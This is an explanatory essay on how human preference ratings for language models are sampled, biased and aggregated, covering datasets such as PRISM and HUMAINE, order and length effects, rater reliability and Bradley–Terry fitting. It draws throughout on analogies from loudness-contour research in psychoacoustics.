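PRISM, a dataset from 2024, linked each person's ratings to a profile of that person. Its creators wanted developers to consider which people supply their data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Meta, introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presented HUMAINE, a leaderboard whose voters are recruited by demographic group. All three authors work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research.

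| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 | 23,404 |
| Countries | 75 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | United States, United Kingdom |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | about 24,000 |
| Comparisons per rater | 19 (median) | 67 (median) | about 1 (mean) |

None of the three datasets is best on every measure. PRISM covers the most countries, but only 1 per cent of its comparisons are in a language other than English, so its raters in most of those countries were people who could use a chatbot in English. In Community Alignment, 66 per cent of comparisons are in a language other than English. HUMAINE has the most raters, but they come from only two countries and made about one comparison each, so it is hard to tell a person's stable preference from a passing one.

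Meta's team ran a separate survey to find out how much people differ. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had edited three of the answers to express different values, such as religious and traditional ones or secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country.

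The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When answering in English, all of them leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and the range of values in their answers covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The exact percentage is uncertain because an AI judge classified the answers, and it was 80 to 91 per cent accurate on answers whose values were already known. Even a well-sampled group of raters cannot choose a kind of answer that no model offers them, so for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told a model to write answers that represented diverse values.

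Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then judged which was better on four qualities and overall. Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank among the 28 models, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

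Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, so the ranking is of little use now. The effect of age is more likely to last. Chance accounts for some of the movement in rank, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, but chance should affect ethnic and political groups too. The comparison between age and ethnicity is less reliable than it looks. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses a later version of the HUMAINE data, counts 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest for the 15 models it analyses. HUMAINE's statistical model pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average, which may make ethnic differences appear smaller than they are.

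A leaderboard can record who its voters are without having a representative sample. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose voters use the company's own chat application. Scale AI advertises "representative rankings from a global user base" and verifies each user's country, education, profession, language and age. The users are spread across the world, with 32 per cent in Asia, 25 per cent in North America, 20 per cent in Europe and 9 per cent in Africa. But 88.6 per cent have a college degree, 58.2 per cent are aged 18 to 34, and only 7.4 per cent are 55 or over. They are also volunteers, who vote unpaid and get free access to leading models, according to a Scale product manager in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI's pool is less concentrated than WebGPT's, since people with fewer than 20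 votes cast 95.3 per cent of the total.

These figures only partly support the common criticism, made in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), that current preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. "Educated" fits InstructGPT and Showdown well, and "English-speaking" fits InstructGPT and PRISM. "Western" fits less well, because more than half of InstructGPT's contractors were from South-East Asia. But those contractors worked under instructions from researchers at an American company, so a rater's nationality doesn't fully show whose standards a rating reflects.

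### Reweighting and its limits

If a sample's proportions differ from the target population's, an analyst can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. For example, if a leaderboard has Showdown's age mix, 7.4 per cent of its voters are 55 or over. To represent a population in which 30 per cent are 55 or over, each older voter gets a weight of 30/7.4, or about 4.1, and each younger voter gets 70/92.6, or about 0.76.

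Suppose also that 60 per cent of younger voters and 40 per cent of older ones prefer model A to model B. The raw result is 58.5 per cent for A, and reweighting lowers it to 54 per cent. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now have a large influence. By the same calculation as for WebGPT's contractors, 1,000 voters with these weights are equivalent to about 573 equally weighted ones.

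HUMAINE uses a more elaborate version called post-stratification. Its statistical model estimates a general score for each AI model, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The analysts then average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the US and UK populations in census data. This makes good use of the data from small groups, but it assumes that the adjustments can simply be added together. If being over 55 changed Republicans' preferences in one direction and Democrats' in the other, the statistical model would miss it.

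Reweighting also assumes that the people in a group who took part resemble those who did not. HUMAINE's participants aged 55 and over all signed up to do paid research online. Giving them more weight makes their share match the population's, but it adds no information about people of the same age who avoid computers. Petrova and colleagues did not sample by gender, education or income, and they acknowledge that doing so could reveal further differences.

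Reweighting can't represent a group that is missing from the sample. The formula would divide by zero, and there are no answers to multiply. HUMAINE has no participants in India, so nobody can reweight it into an Indian leaderboard. The same limit applies to equal-loudness contours. ISO could offer age corrections up to 60 in 1961 because Robinson and Dadson had tested people of that age. The current contours are far more accurate for young listeners, but no reweighting of data from people aged 17 to 30 could produce a contour for 60-year-olds.

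### Experts and lay raters

A representative sample is the wrong choice for some questions. For example, a vote among the general public is a poor way to find out whether a drug dose recommended by a chatbot is safe. This is a practical concern for leaderboards such as HUMAINE, where 71.5 per cent of conversations were requests for information and health was the most common subject, at 12.9 per cent. Petrova and colleagues recruited participants for their age, ethnicity and politics, not for medical knowledge.

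Lay raters also make predictable mistakes. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that human raters give too little weight to factual errors and are biased by an assertive tone. Raters can therefore prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. As with the 1956 contours, adding more people would not correct an error they all share.

Developers have responded by hiring people with relevant knowledge or keeping others away from questions they cannot judge. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, though some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI announced rankings that relied on "verified domain experts". Experts are most useful where an answer can be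 right or wrong but no program can check it, as in much of medicine and law.

Experts' authority does not extend to questions of value. A cancer specialist can say how much longer a treatment is likely to keep a patient alive, but not how much sickness the extra months are worth to that patient. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. A psychologist might know which reply tends to comfort which people, but no qualification makes one reply correct for everybody. Gârbacea argues that averaging cannot reconcile such differences without imposing somebody's values. Handing the decision to experts has the same problem, and experts are also likely to be older, richer and better educated than most users.

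Experts can also be poor judges of what helps everyone else. Gârbacea points out that experts tend to want technical depth and precise terms, whereas beginners need accessible explanations. A doctor might give the highest rating to an answer that most patients could not follow.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. This approach favours the people who bear the consequences, rather than those who know most or are most typical, and it can conflict with both of those alternatives. A census-weighted sample, for example, would give a small minority very little influence over answers about itself.

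Many questions to chatbots mix fact and value, so a developer may need more than one panel. Doctors could judge whether advice about a drug is accurate, while patients judge whether it is clear and respectful. To combine their ratings into a single score, the developer would have to decide how much clarity can make up for a loss of accuracy, and neither panel's expertise covers that decision.

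## Asking the question without shaping the answer

The way a developer asks a question can give all the raters the same error, which averaging cannot remove. Suppose that 48 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the rating page always shows A first. If being shown first adds five percentage points to an answer's share of the votes, A will get about 53 per cent. Collecting more votes will then make the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

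Recruiting different people would not help, because the fault is in the question. Loudness researchers have long had to deal with such faults, because they have to choose which tones to play.

### Two procedures for matching loudness

Fletcher and Munson's fixed-level procedure is called the method of constant stimuli. For example, the experimenter might hold a 100 Hz tone at 60 dB, which has a loudness level of 34.3 phons in ISO's tables, and pick nine levels for the 1,000 Hz reference tone, from 22 to 46 dB in steps of 3 dB. The experimenter plays the nine levels in random order over many trials and works out how often the listener called the reference tone louder at each level. The share might be 2 per cent at 22 dB and 98 per cent at 46 dB. The match is the level at which an S-shaped curve through the nine shares crosses 50 per cent.

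The drawback is that the experimenter must choose the levels before knowing where the match is. The adaptive procedure that Lydolf and Møller used with their 27 listeners largely avoids this by homing in on each listener's match. They held the reference tone fixed and varied the low tone:

1. The computer first plays the low tone at the level where the 1987 ISO contour predicts a match.
2. It moves the tone up and down in 10 dB steps until the listener has called it both louder and softer than the reference. This takes four or five trials and gives a rough estimate.
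3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the answers so far. The curve's mean is the current estimate of the match, and its standard deviation describes how gradually the answers change from "softer" to "louder".
4. It picks the next level at random from five points: the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below it. If the curve is right, the listener will call the low tone louder about 2, 16, 50, 84 or 98 per cent of the time at these points.
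5. It updates the curve after each answer, and stops when it has used all five points.

Levels near the mean are the most informative but the hardest to judge. Lydolf and Møller included the outer points partly so their listeners wouldn't face one difficult comparison after another.

### The pull towards the middle

With either procedure, a listener's answer to one pair can depend on the other pairs. Gabriel and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg found in 1994 that matches shift towards the middle of the range of levels presented. *Comparison of different psychoacoustic techniques to measure loudness functions*, a chapter from the same university, reports this result and adds that the shift is larger when the two tones are further apart in frequency.

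In the example above, the nine reference levels were centred on 34 dB, almost exactly at the match. If the experimenter had used levels from 34 to 58 dB, nearly every reference tone would have sounded louder than the low tone. A listener who expects to give both answers about equally often may then start to call the weaker reference tones "softer", which moves the 50 per cent point upwards. This is only one possible reason for the shift. Whatever the reason, all the listeners hear the same range, so their errors go in the same direction.

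To guard against such effects, Lydolf and Møller randomised which tone came first and gave listeners a 30-second pause after each match. Sessions lasted 10 to 13 minutes, with breaks of about the same length. Even so, the final estimates between 80 and 800 Hz were systematically 1 to 2 dB above the rough ones from the first few trials.

They thought the context effect was the most likely cause. The 1987 contour was too low, so the procedure usually began with low tones that were too soft, and this pulled the rough estimate down. Later trials were balanced around the match. But Gabriel had found that levels above the match pull it up more than levels below pull it down, so the final estimate was probably slightly too high. If this account is right, the true match lies between the two estimates, and neither is wrong by more than about 2 dB.

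The range of levels presented does not always affect ratings. In the Oldenburg chapter's own experiment, five members of the research group rated the loudness of a band of noise, once with levels from 0 to 60 dB above normal threshold and once with levels from 30 to 90 dB. Their ratings of the levels common to both ranges were nearly identical under all three rating methods. Earlier researchers had reported strong context effects for the last method, but these listeners had already heard both ranges before they used it. It also offered 50 categories, so they may have had little need to stretch the scale. The evidence is limited because it comes from five experienced colleagues, but it suggests that letting people hear the full range first may reduce the effect of range.

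### Could the range explain the 1956 error?

Robinson and Dadson varied the reference tone, so any pull acted on the reference. Suppose, as before, that their 40-phon contour was 14 dB too low at 100 Hz. Their listeners would then have matched a low tone to a 40 dB reference when the correct match was about 22 dB. That 18 dB shift is roughly ten times the difference that Lydolf and Møller found.

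Constant stimuli could produce a larger shift than an adaptive procedure, because the levels do not move towards the listener's match. But an 18 dB shift is hard to believe. If the listener's match shifted half the distance from the true match to the middle of the range, the middle would have to be 36 dB above the true match. Almost every reference tone would then have sounded much louder than the low tone, and the experimenters would surely have noticed.

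Fletcher and Munson's 1933 results are further evidence that the method alone doesn't explain the errors in the 1956 contours. In Suzuki and colleagues' list, only the 1933 and 1956 studies varied the reference tone, and both used constant stimuli. Yet the 1933 contour is close to the modern one at 40 phons, and at higher levels it deviates in the opposite direction from the 1956 contours. The choice of levels could still have mattered, since two laboratories that centre their ranges of levels differently can get opposite errors from the same method.

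The context effect is therefore more likely to explain part of the error than all of it. A pull that grows with frequency separation would fit the increase in error below the 400 Hz dip that Sone and Suzuki reproduced. The modern contours may also have a small bias. All the recent studies whose methods Suzuki and colleagues list held the reference tone fixed, so their agreement can't rule out an error caused by fixing it.

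### Ratings that stretch to fit

The range of sounds also affects people who give ratings instead of matches. They tend to use every category on the scale even when they hear only part of the possible range, so the Oldenburg chapter compares the scale to rubber.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect for computer-generated voices. They began with a test in which 304 people had rated 187 systems, including some natural speech, on a five-point scale. They then had new listeners rate only the best half, others only the best quarter, and so on down to the best 11. Listeners who heard only those 11 often gave the lowest rating, which nobody had given to any of their samples in the original test. The system that came last among the 11 scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally, while the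 largest gain in any of the new tests was 0.15.

Chance cannot explain such a large drop. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of an average of 304 ratings is only 0.06. The listeners were different, but a stricter group would have rated the best systems lower too. Listeners did not fully adjust their use of the scale, since they still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

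The narrow test was better for comparing good systems. It found 25 statistically significant differences among the 11, compared with two in the original data. But its scores meant little outside the test, so *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers to include a competitor's system in their own test rather than cite its score from another paper. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in many respects, but stronger competitors probably explain part of the drop. Chatbot scores on a ten-point scale could fall in the same way as rival models improve.

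### Order

Pairwise comparisons don't use a numerical scale, but one answer has to come first, and the order can affect which one is chosen. Recent measurements of this effect come mainly from AI judges, so they show how large it can be, but not how large it is in people. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used AI judges to compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6 per cent of the time when it came first and 20.2 per cent when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed closely, so a check of repeatability alone would have made the judges look reliable.

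In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reversed its verdict less often, in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. It slightly favoured the item shown second in the first study, but barely did so in the other. A correction for this bias that a developer works out on one question may therefore be wrong for the next.

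### Length and style

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length on human experts. In their legal tasks, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, so a lawyer could have been right almost every time by always choosing the longer answer. To separate length from quality, they kept the better answer and had the model lengthen the weaker one, reversing the gap in word count while keeping it about the same size. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 new comparisons. They had chosen the better answer 70.3 per cent of the time before the change, and now chose it 43.7 per cent of the time. The drop of 27 points has a wide confidence interval, from 11 to 41 points.

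The better answer originally beat an even split by 20 points. Length accounts for about 13 of those points if it helps the better answer in the first case as much as it hurts it in the second. This could overstate the bias, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and that may be what the lawyers are rewarding.

The effect looks smaller in ordinary data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined existing human preferences and found a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer answers and a slight preference for a positive emotional tone. Length and tone each had at most a limited influence by themselves. The findings are compatible because some long answers are padded or off the point, so length can have a weak overall association with choices even if raters reward it when other things are equal.

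### Scores or choices

The length experiment also affects how to interpret the advantage Yang and colleagues found for pairwise choices over rubrics. The wide gap in rank correlation comes from pooled judgements. The two methods were much closer on single judgements, where lawyers chose the better answer in 66.9 per cent of pairwise comparisons and gave it the higher rubric score 54.2 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. If length produced much of the 66.9 per cent figure, pairwise choices may be only slightly better at detecting other kinds of quality.

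*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices using the same judges and the same items, though the items were Chinese paintings, not AI outputs. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for pairwise choices when the researchers equalised the numbers.

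A likely reason is that a strict expert and a generous one can give very different scores but still choose the same painting from a pair. However, pairwise choices cannot show whether the better painting is any good. Agreement also does not prove accuracy, because raters who all favour long answers will agree closely with one another.

### Wording and instructions

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the wording of the question changes people's choices. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Participants compared two paths that a vehicle took across a grid, where it gained or lost points. The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

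- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, moving choices towards the path with more points. The researchers meant the question about decision-making to favour the path closer to the best possible play, but it had no significant effect. In a follow-up with ten people per question, one wording moved choices significantly towards a criterion the researchers had not been targeting. Training people to apply a particular rule had a stronger effect than rewording the question. The groups were tiny and the game was simple, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

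Instructions can also affect how people treat particular items. Some listening tests include deliberately degraded recordings, called anchors, to give listeners a fixed point of comparison. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes a group of listeners whose training mentioned anchors. These listeners rated the same recordings substantially lower when they were presented as anchors than when they appeared among other recordings of the same type. Developers who use anchors to compare rounds of AI ratings should therefore avoid telling raters which items are anchors.

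There may be no neutral way to ask people to rate AI outputs. Most listeners understand "Which tone is louder?" in much the same way, but raters asked "Which answer is more helpful?" have to decide what counts as helpful. Instructions that define helpfulness make raters more consistent by replacing some of their judgement with the developer's.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes have no preference that a poor question could distort. They draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people often gave very different answers when asked the same political question months later. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Later research found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they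 choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about questions of value and unfamiliar topics, where they want developers to check that a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They also accept that a weak preference, such as choosing A in 75 per cent of contexts, can be worth training on.

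Their data show that some raters are inconsistent, but give less evidence of why. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of these cases (20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those the items were exactly the same. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of those 44 cases, or 57 per cent, as having no real preference behind them. They had already selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the figure doesn't mean that 57 per cent of all ratings are empty. The classification also depended on their own view of which content could support a preference. PRISM's raters scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so a greeting could look good next to one set of replies and dull next to another. That would be a context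 effect, and the rater might have had a real preference each time.

They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. There were only three such pairs of prompts, and the result depends on whether the rewording left the meaning unchanged.

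The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, so inconsistency does not simply cancel out when ratings are averaged. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but if the two halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points. Removing highly inconsistent raters also reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

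### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. Their hypothesis is that people under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If f is the fraction of judgements that people make in this state, and δ is the resulting change in the probability of choosing the comforting answer, then

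shift in the pooled preference = f × δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points however many raters take part. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a move from 50 to 53 per cent adds 0.12 to the difference between the two answers' scores. Training can then magnify the effect. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting answer instead of the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3.

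None of these numbers comes from measurements of raters. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say direct evidence about preference raters is limited. They predict that raters' preference for comforting answers will increase with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires access to companies' rater records. They also predict that the affected models will be especially comforting on prompts about distress. Outsiders could test that, but the same pattern might appear if a company deliberately made its chatbot comforting.

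### Checks a designer can run

The simplest check is to swap the order. A developer can randomly assign half the raters to see A first and half to see B first, then average A's share of the votes across the two groups. For the human edits in *MEDit-Bench*, 55.6 and 20.2 per cent average to 37.9 per cent. The two original figures are still worth publishing, because a judge who always picks the first item would average 50 per cent, which looks like a tie between equally good answers. The equivalent in loudness matching is to measure twice, holding a different tone fixed each time, and average the results.

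To test for range effects, the designer can show the same few items to two random groups of raters, alongside strong alternatives for one group and weak ones for the other. If the items' scores differ between groups, they depend on the comparison set. A loudness experimenter can do the same with two ranges of levels, one centred above the expected match and one below. The effect of length needs a separate test, in which the weaker answer is sometimes the longer one.

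Asking raters to judge the same items again shows whether their answers are stable and helps separate noise from disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called one answer "much better", they favoured it again 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" cases. This gives a cleaner signal but leaves out mild preferences, which may be common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified human evaluators were often inconsistent, particularly on difficult pairs. Repetition cannot detect a stable bias, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, as will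 one who always takes it to mean "comforting".

A second rating method can reveal biases in the first. Developers could collect both scores and pairwise choices for a sample of items, and compare the sizes of the gaps as well as the rankings. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) found that a standard five-category listening test ranked speech systems in roughly the same order as two more detailed tests, but with different gaps between them. The gaps matter for a reward model because training depends on how much better one answer scores than another. If two methods disagree, the comparison does not show which is right. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by constructing answers of known intended quality, but then had to run another experiment to find out how much of that quality was due to length.

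## Combining many judgements into one number

Suppose 100 people compare two of a chatbot's answers. Seventy prefer answer A by 1 unit, and thirty prefer answer B by 4 units. Even if everyone judges carefully and honestly, the developer still has to combine the judgements, and the usual methods rank the two answers differently.

| Method | What it estimates | Calculation | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
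| Mean | The average value people get | (70 × 1 − 30 × 4) / 100 = −0.5 | B, by 0.5 |
| Median | The preference of the person in the middle | The 50th and 51st people both prefer A by 1 | A, by 1 |
| Majority vote | Which answer more people prefer | 70 against 30 | A |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | The scores that best predict the whole group's choices | 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517 | A, by 0.07 |

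The last row uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, a person who values A 1 unit more than B chooses A with probability 0.731, and a person who values B 4 units more than A chooses A with probability 0.018. A therefore wins 51.7 per cent of the pooled choices. If the developer fits one score per answer to those choices, A's score will be higher than B's by ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07.

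Stronger preferences among the thirty could not have changed this result. If they valued B a million units above A, they would choose it every time, and A would still receive 0.7 × 0.731, or 51.2 per cent, of the choices. By contrast, B has the higher mean value as soon as the thirty value it more than 2.33 units above A.

A lead of 0.07 is small, but with a penalty strength of 0.1, as in the earlier example of raters under strain, training would roughly double the odds that the model gives answer A. A developer would need about 3,400 comparisons for the lead to reach two standard errors, so a smaller dataset could easily favour either answer.

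The mean reflects how strongly people feel, but this makes it easy to manipulate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 when two others give it 6. An honest rating makes the mean 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to the person's real opinion. The median is 6 either way. People who only want to move the median closer to their true rating never gain by misreporting it.

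### Weighting raters by reliability

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and some raters make more of them than others. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method for this situation in 1979. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together:

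1. Take the most common answer to each question as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional truth.
3. Calculate how probable each possible answer is, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and says yes, while two raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time say no. A majority vote gives "no". If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so weighting the raters by accuracy gives "yes" with 80 per cent probability.

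This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters share a bias towards long answers, the method will score them as reliable and the people who judge the content as less reliable.

The method also assumes that every question has a correct answer. Suppose the questions are matters of taste, and 30 of 100 raters agree with the other 70 on only half of them. In the simplest version of the method, with two possible answers, the 30 appear to be 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than tossing a coin, so their votes get no weight.

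Liu and colleagues describe a similar approach for pairwise comparisons. It adds a reliability parameter w for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(a − b)))

The larger w is, the more closely a rater's choices follow the shared scores. Liu and colleagues mention as a drawback that w is the same for all prompts, although a person may judge some subjects well and others poorly.

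Suppose each of the seventy and the thirty in the example judges the pair many times, so that the developer can estimate w. The formula fits perfectly if A is better by 1 unit, the seventy have w = 1 and the thirty have w = −4, which would mean that the thirty reliably choose the worse answer. It fits equally well if B is better by 1 unit, the seventy have w = −1 and the thirty have w = 4, so the developer can't tell from the data which group reliably chooses the worse answer.

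If the developer rules out negative values of w, the best fit puts B ahead and gives the seventy a w of zero. The thirty choose B 98 per cent of the time, while the seventy choose A only 73 per cent of the time, so treating the seventy as guessing reduces accuracy less than treating the thirty that way. This result agrees with the mean, but only because the people with strong feelings in the example are also the most consistent. Thirty people who cared little but chose B as consistently would have had the same effect on the fit.

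### Fitting the 2003 loudness curves

The loudness researchers also had to combine judgements from people who disagreed, and they did so in stages. Suzuki and colleagues started from a formula for how loudness grows with sound pressure, so that data at one loudness level would help determine the contours at the others. If they had instead drawn a smooth curve through the data at each level separately, the curves might have fitted together badly.

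Takeshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of loudness functions suitable for drawing equal-loudness-level contours*, tested five such formulas. They measured matches between tones of 125 and 1,000 Hz from 70 phons down to 5, and found that three of the formulas fitted well over the whole range. They chose the one with the fewest parameters. It could also use the hearing threshold as a data point, which made the estimates more stable. The formula is

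S = a(p^(2α) − p_t^(2α))

where S is loudness, p is the tone's sound pressure, p_t is the pressure at the hearing threshold, and a and α are constants. Loudness is zero at the threshold, and well above it loudness grows as a power of the pressure. Using this formula for the contours assumes that a form tested at 125 Hz also holds at other frequencies, though α can vary.

Two tones are equally loud when their values of S are equal. Suzuki and colleagues added a factor U for how much the head and ear strengthen or weaken a tone compared with one of 1,000 Hz. The condition for a match is then

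(U·p)^(2α) − (U·p_t)^(2α) = p_r^(2α_r) − p_rt^(2α_r)

where the left side describes the test tone and the right side, marked r, describes the 1,000 Hz reference tone.

Matches alone can't determine all the exponents. Well above the threshold, they show only how fast the loudness of one tone grows compared with another. For example, between 40 and 80 phons the 100 Hz contour rises by 28.3 dB, while the 1,000 Hz tone rises by 40 dB. The exponent at 100 Hz must therefore be about 1.4 times the exponent at 1,000 Hz, but multiplying both by the same number would fit the matches equally well.

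Suzuki and colleagues therefore took the exponent at 1,000 Hz from another kind of experiment, in which listeners give numbers to loudness. The typical exponent from such experiments is 0.27. They assumed that it combines the growth of the sensation with people's habits in assigning numbers, which an earlier study had put at 1.08, and divided one by the other to get 0.25. The fit then went as follows:

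1. **Thresholds.** They averaged the measured thresholds at each frequency from 20 to 18,000 Hz without weighting, and smoothed the averages across frequency. As well as the loudness studies, they used four studies that had measured only thresholds.
2. **Exponents.** At each frequency, they found the values of α and U that brought the formula closest to the pooled loudness data, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. They then smoothed α across frequency.
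3. **Ear factors.** They kept the smoothed values of α, estimated U again at each frequency, and smoothed U as well.

Unweighted averaging gives every threshold value the same weight, even if one study tested 10 people and another tested 30. The larger study should get more weight, but less than three times as much, because laboratories differ in equipment and procedure. Three times would be right if chance differences between listeners were the only source of error. If the standard deviation is 5 dB between people and 2 dB between laboratories, the error variances are 25/10 + 4 = 6.5 and 25/30 + 4 = 4.8, so the larger study should get only about 1.3 times the weight. The 1956 error was also a good reason not to let one large study dominate.

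Least squares estimates a mean, so a study with unusual results can shift the curve towards its results. The smoothing assumes that α and U change gradually with frequency, which is reasonable for an ear but can flatten a real bump. Suzuki and colleagues report that the final formula fits the data well except near the threshold and at very high levels.

Well above the threshold, averaging people's matches in decibels gives a meaningful average listener. The formula fitted to the matches predicts that each listener's matches lie on a straight line when both levels are in decibels. The lines may differ between listeners, but their average is also a straight line, with the average slope and height. A pooled score lacks this advantage because the Bradley–Terry formula is an S-shaped curve, and the average of several such curves generally does not have the same form. A single curve fitted to everybody's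 choices need not describe the average of their values.

### What a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people's choices depend on "hidden context", the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model has no information about, such as who the person is.

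The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who studied voting in eighteenth-century France. Voters rank the candidates, and the candidate with the most points wins. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. An AI output's Borda count is its average chance of being chosen over a randomly selected alternative.

The proof is short if each output has its own score and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its main step to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best-fitting scores, each output's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate:

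actual average of P(A chosen over X) = average of 1 / (1 + e^(x − a))

where both averages cover the alternatives X that raters compare with A. If the two sides differed, moving A's score slightly would improve the fit. The right side increases with a, so an output with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. People's values appear nowhere in the equation except through their choices.

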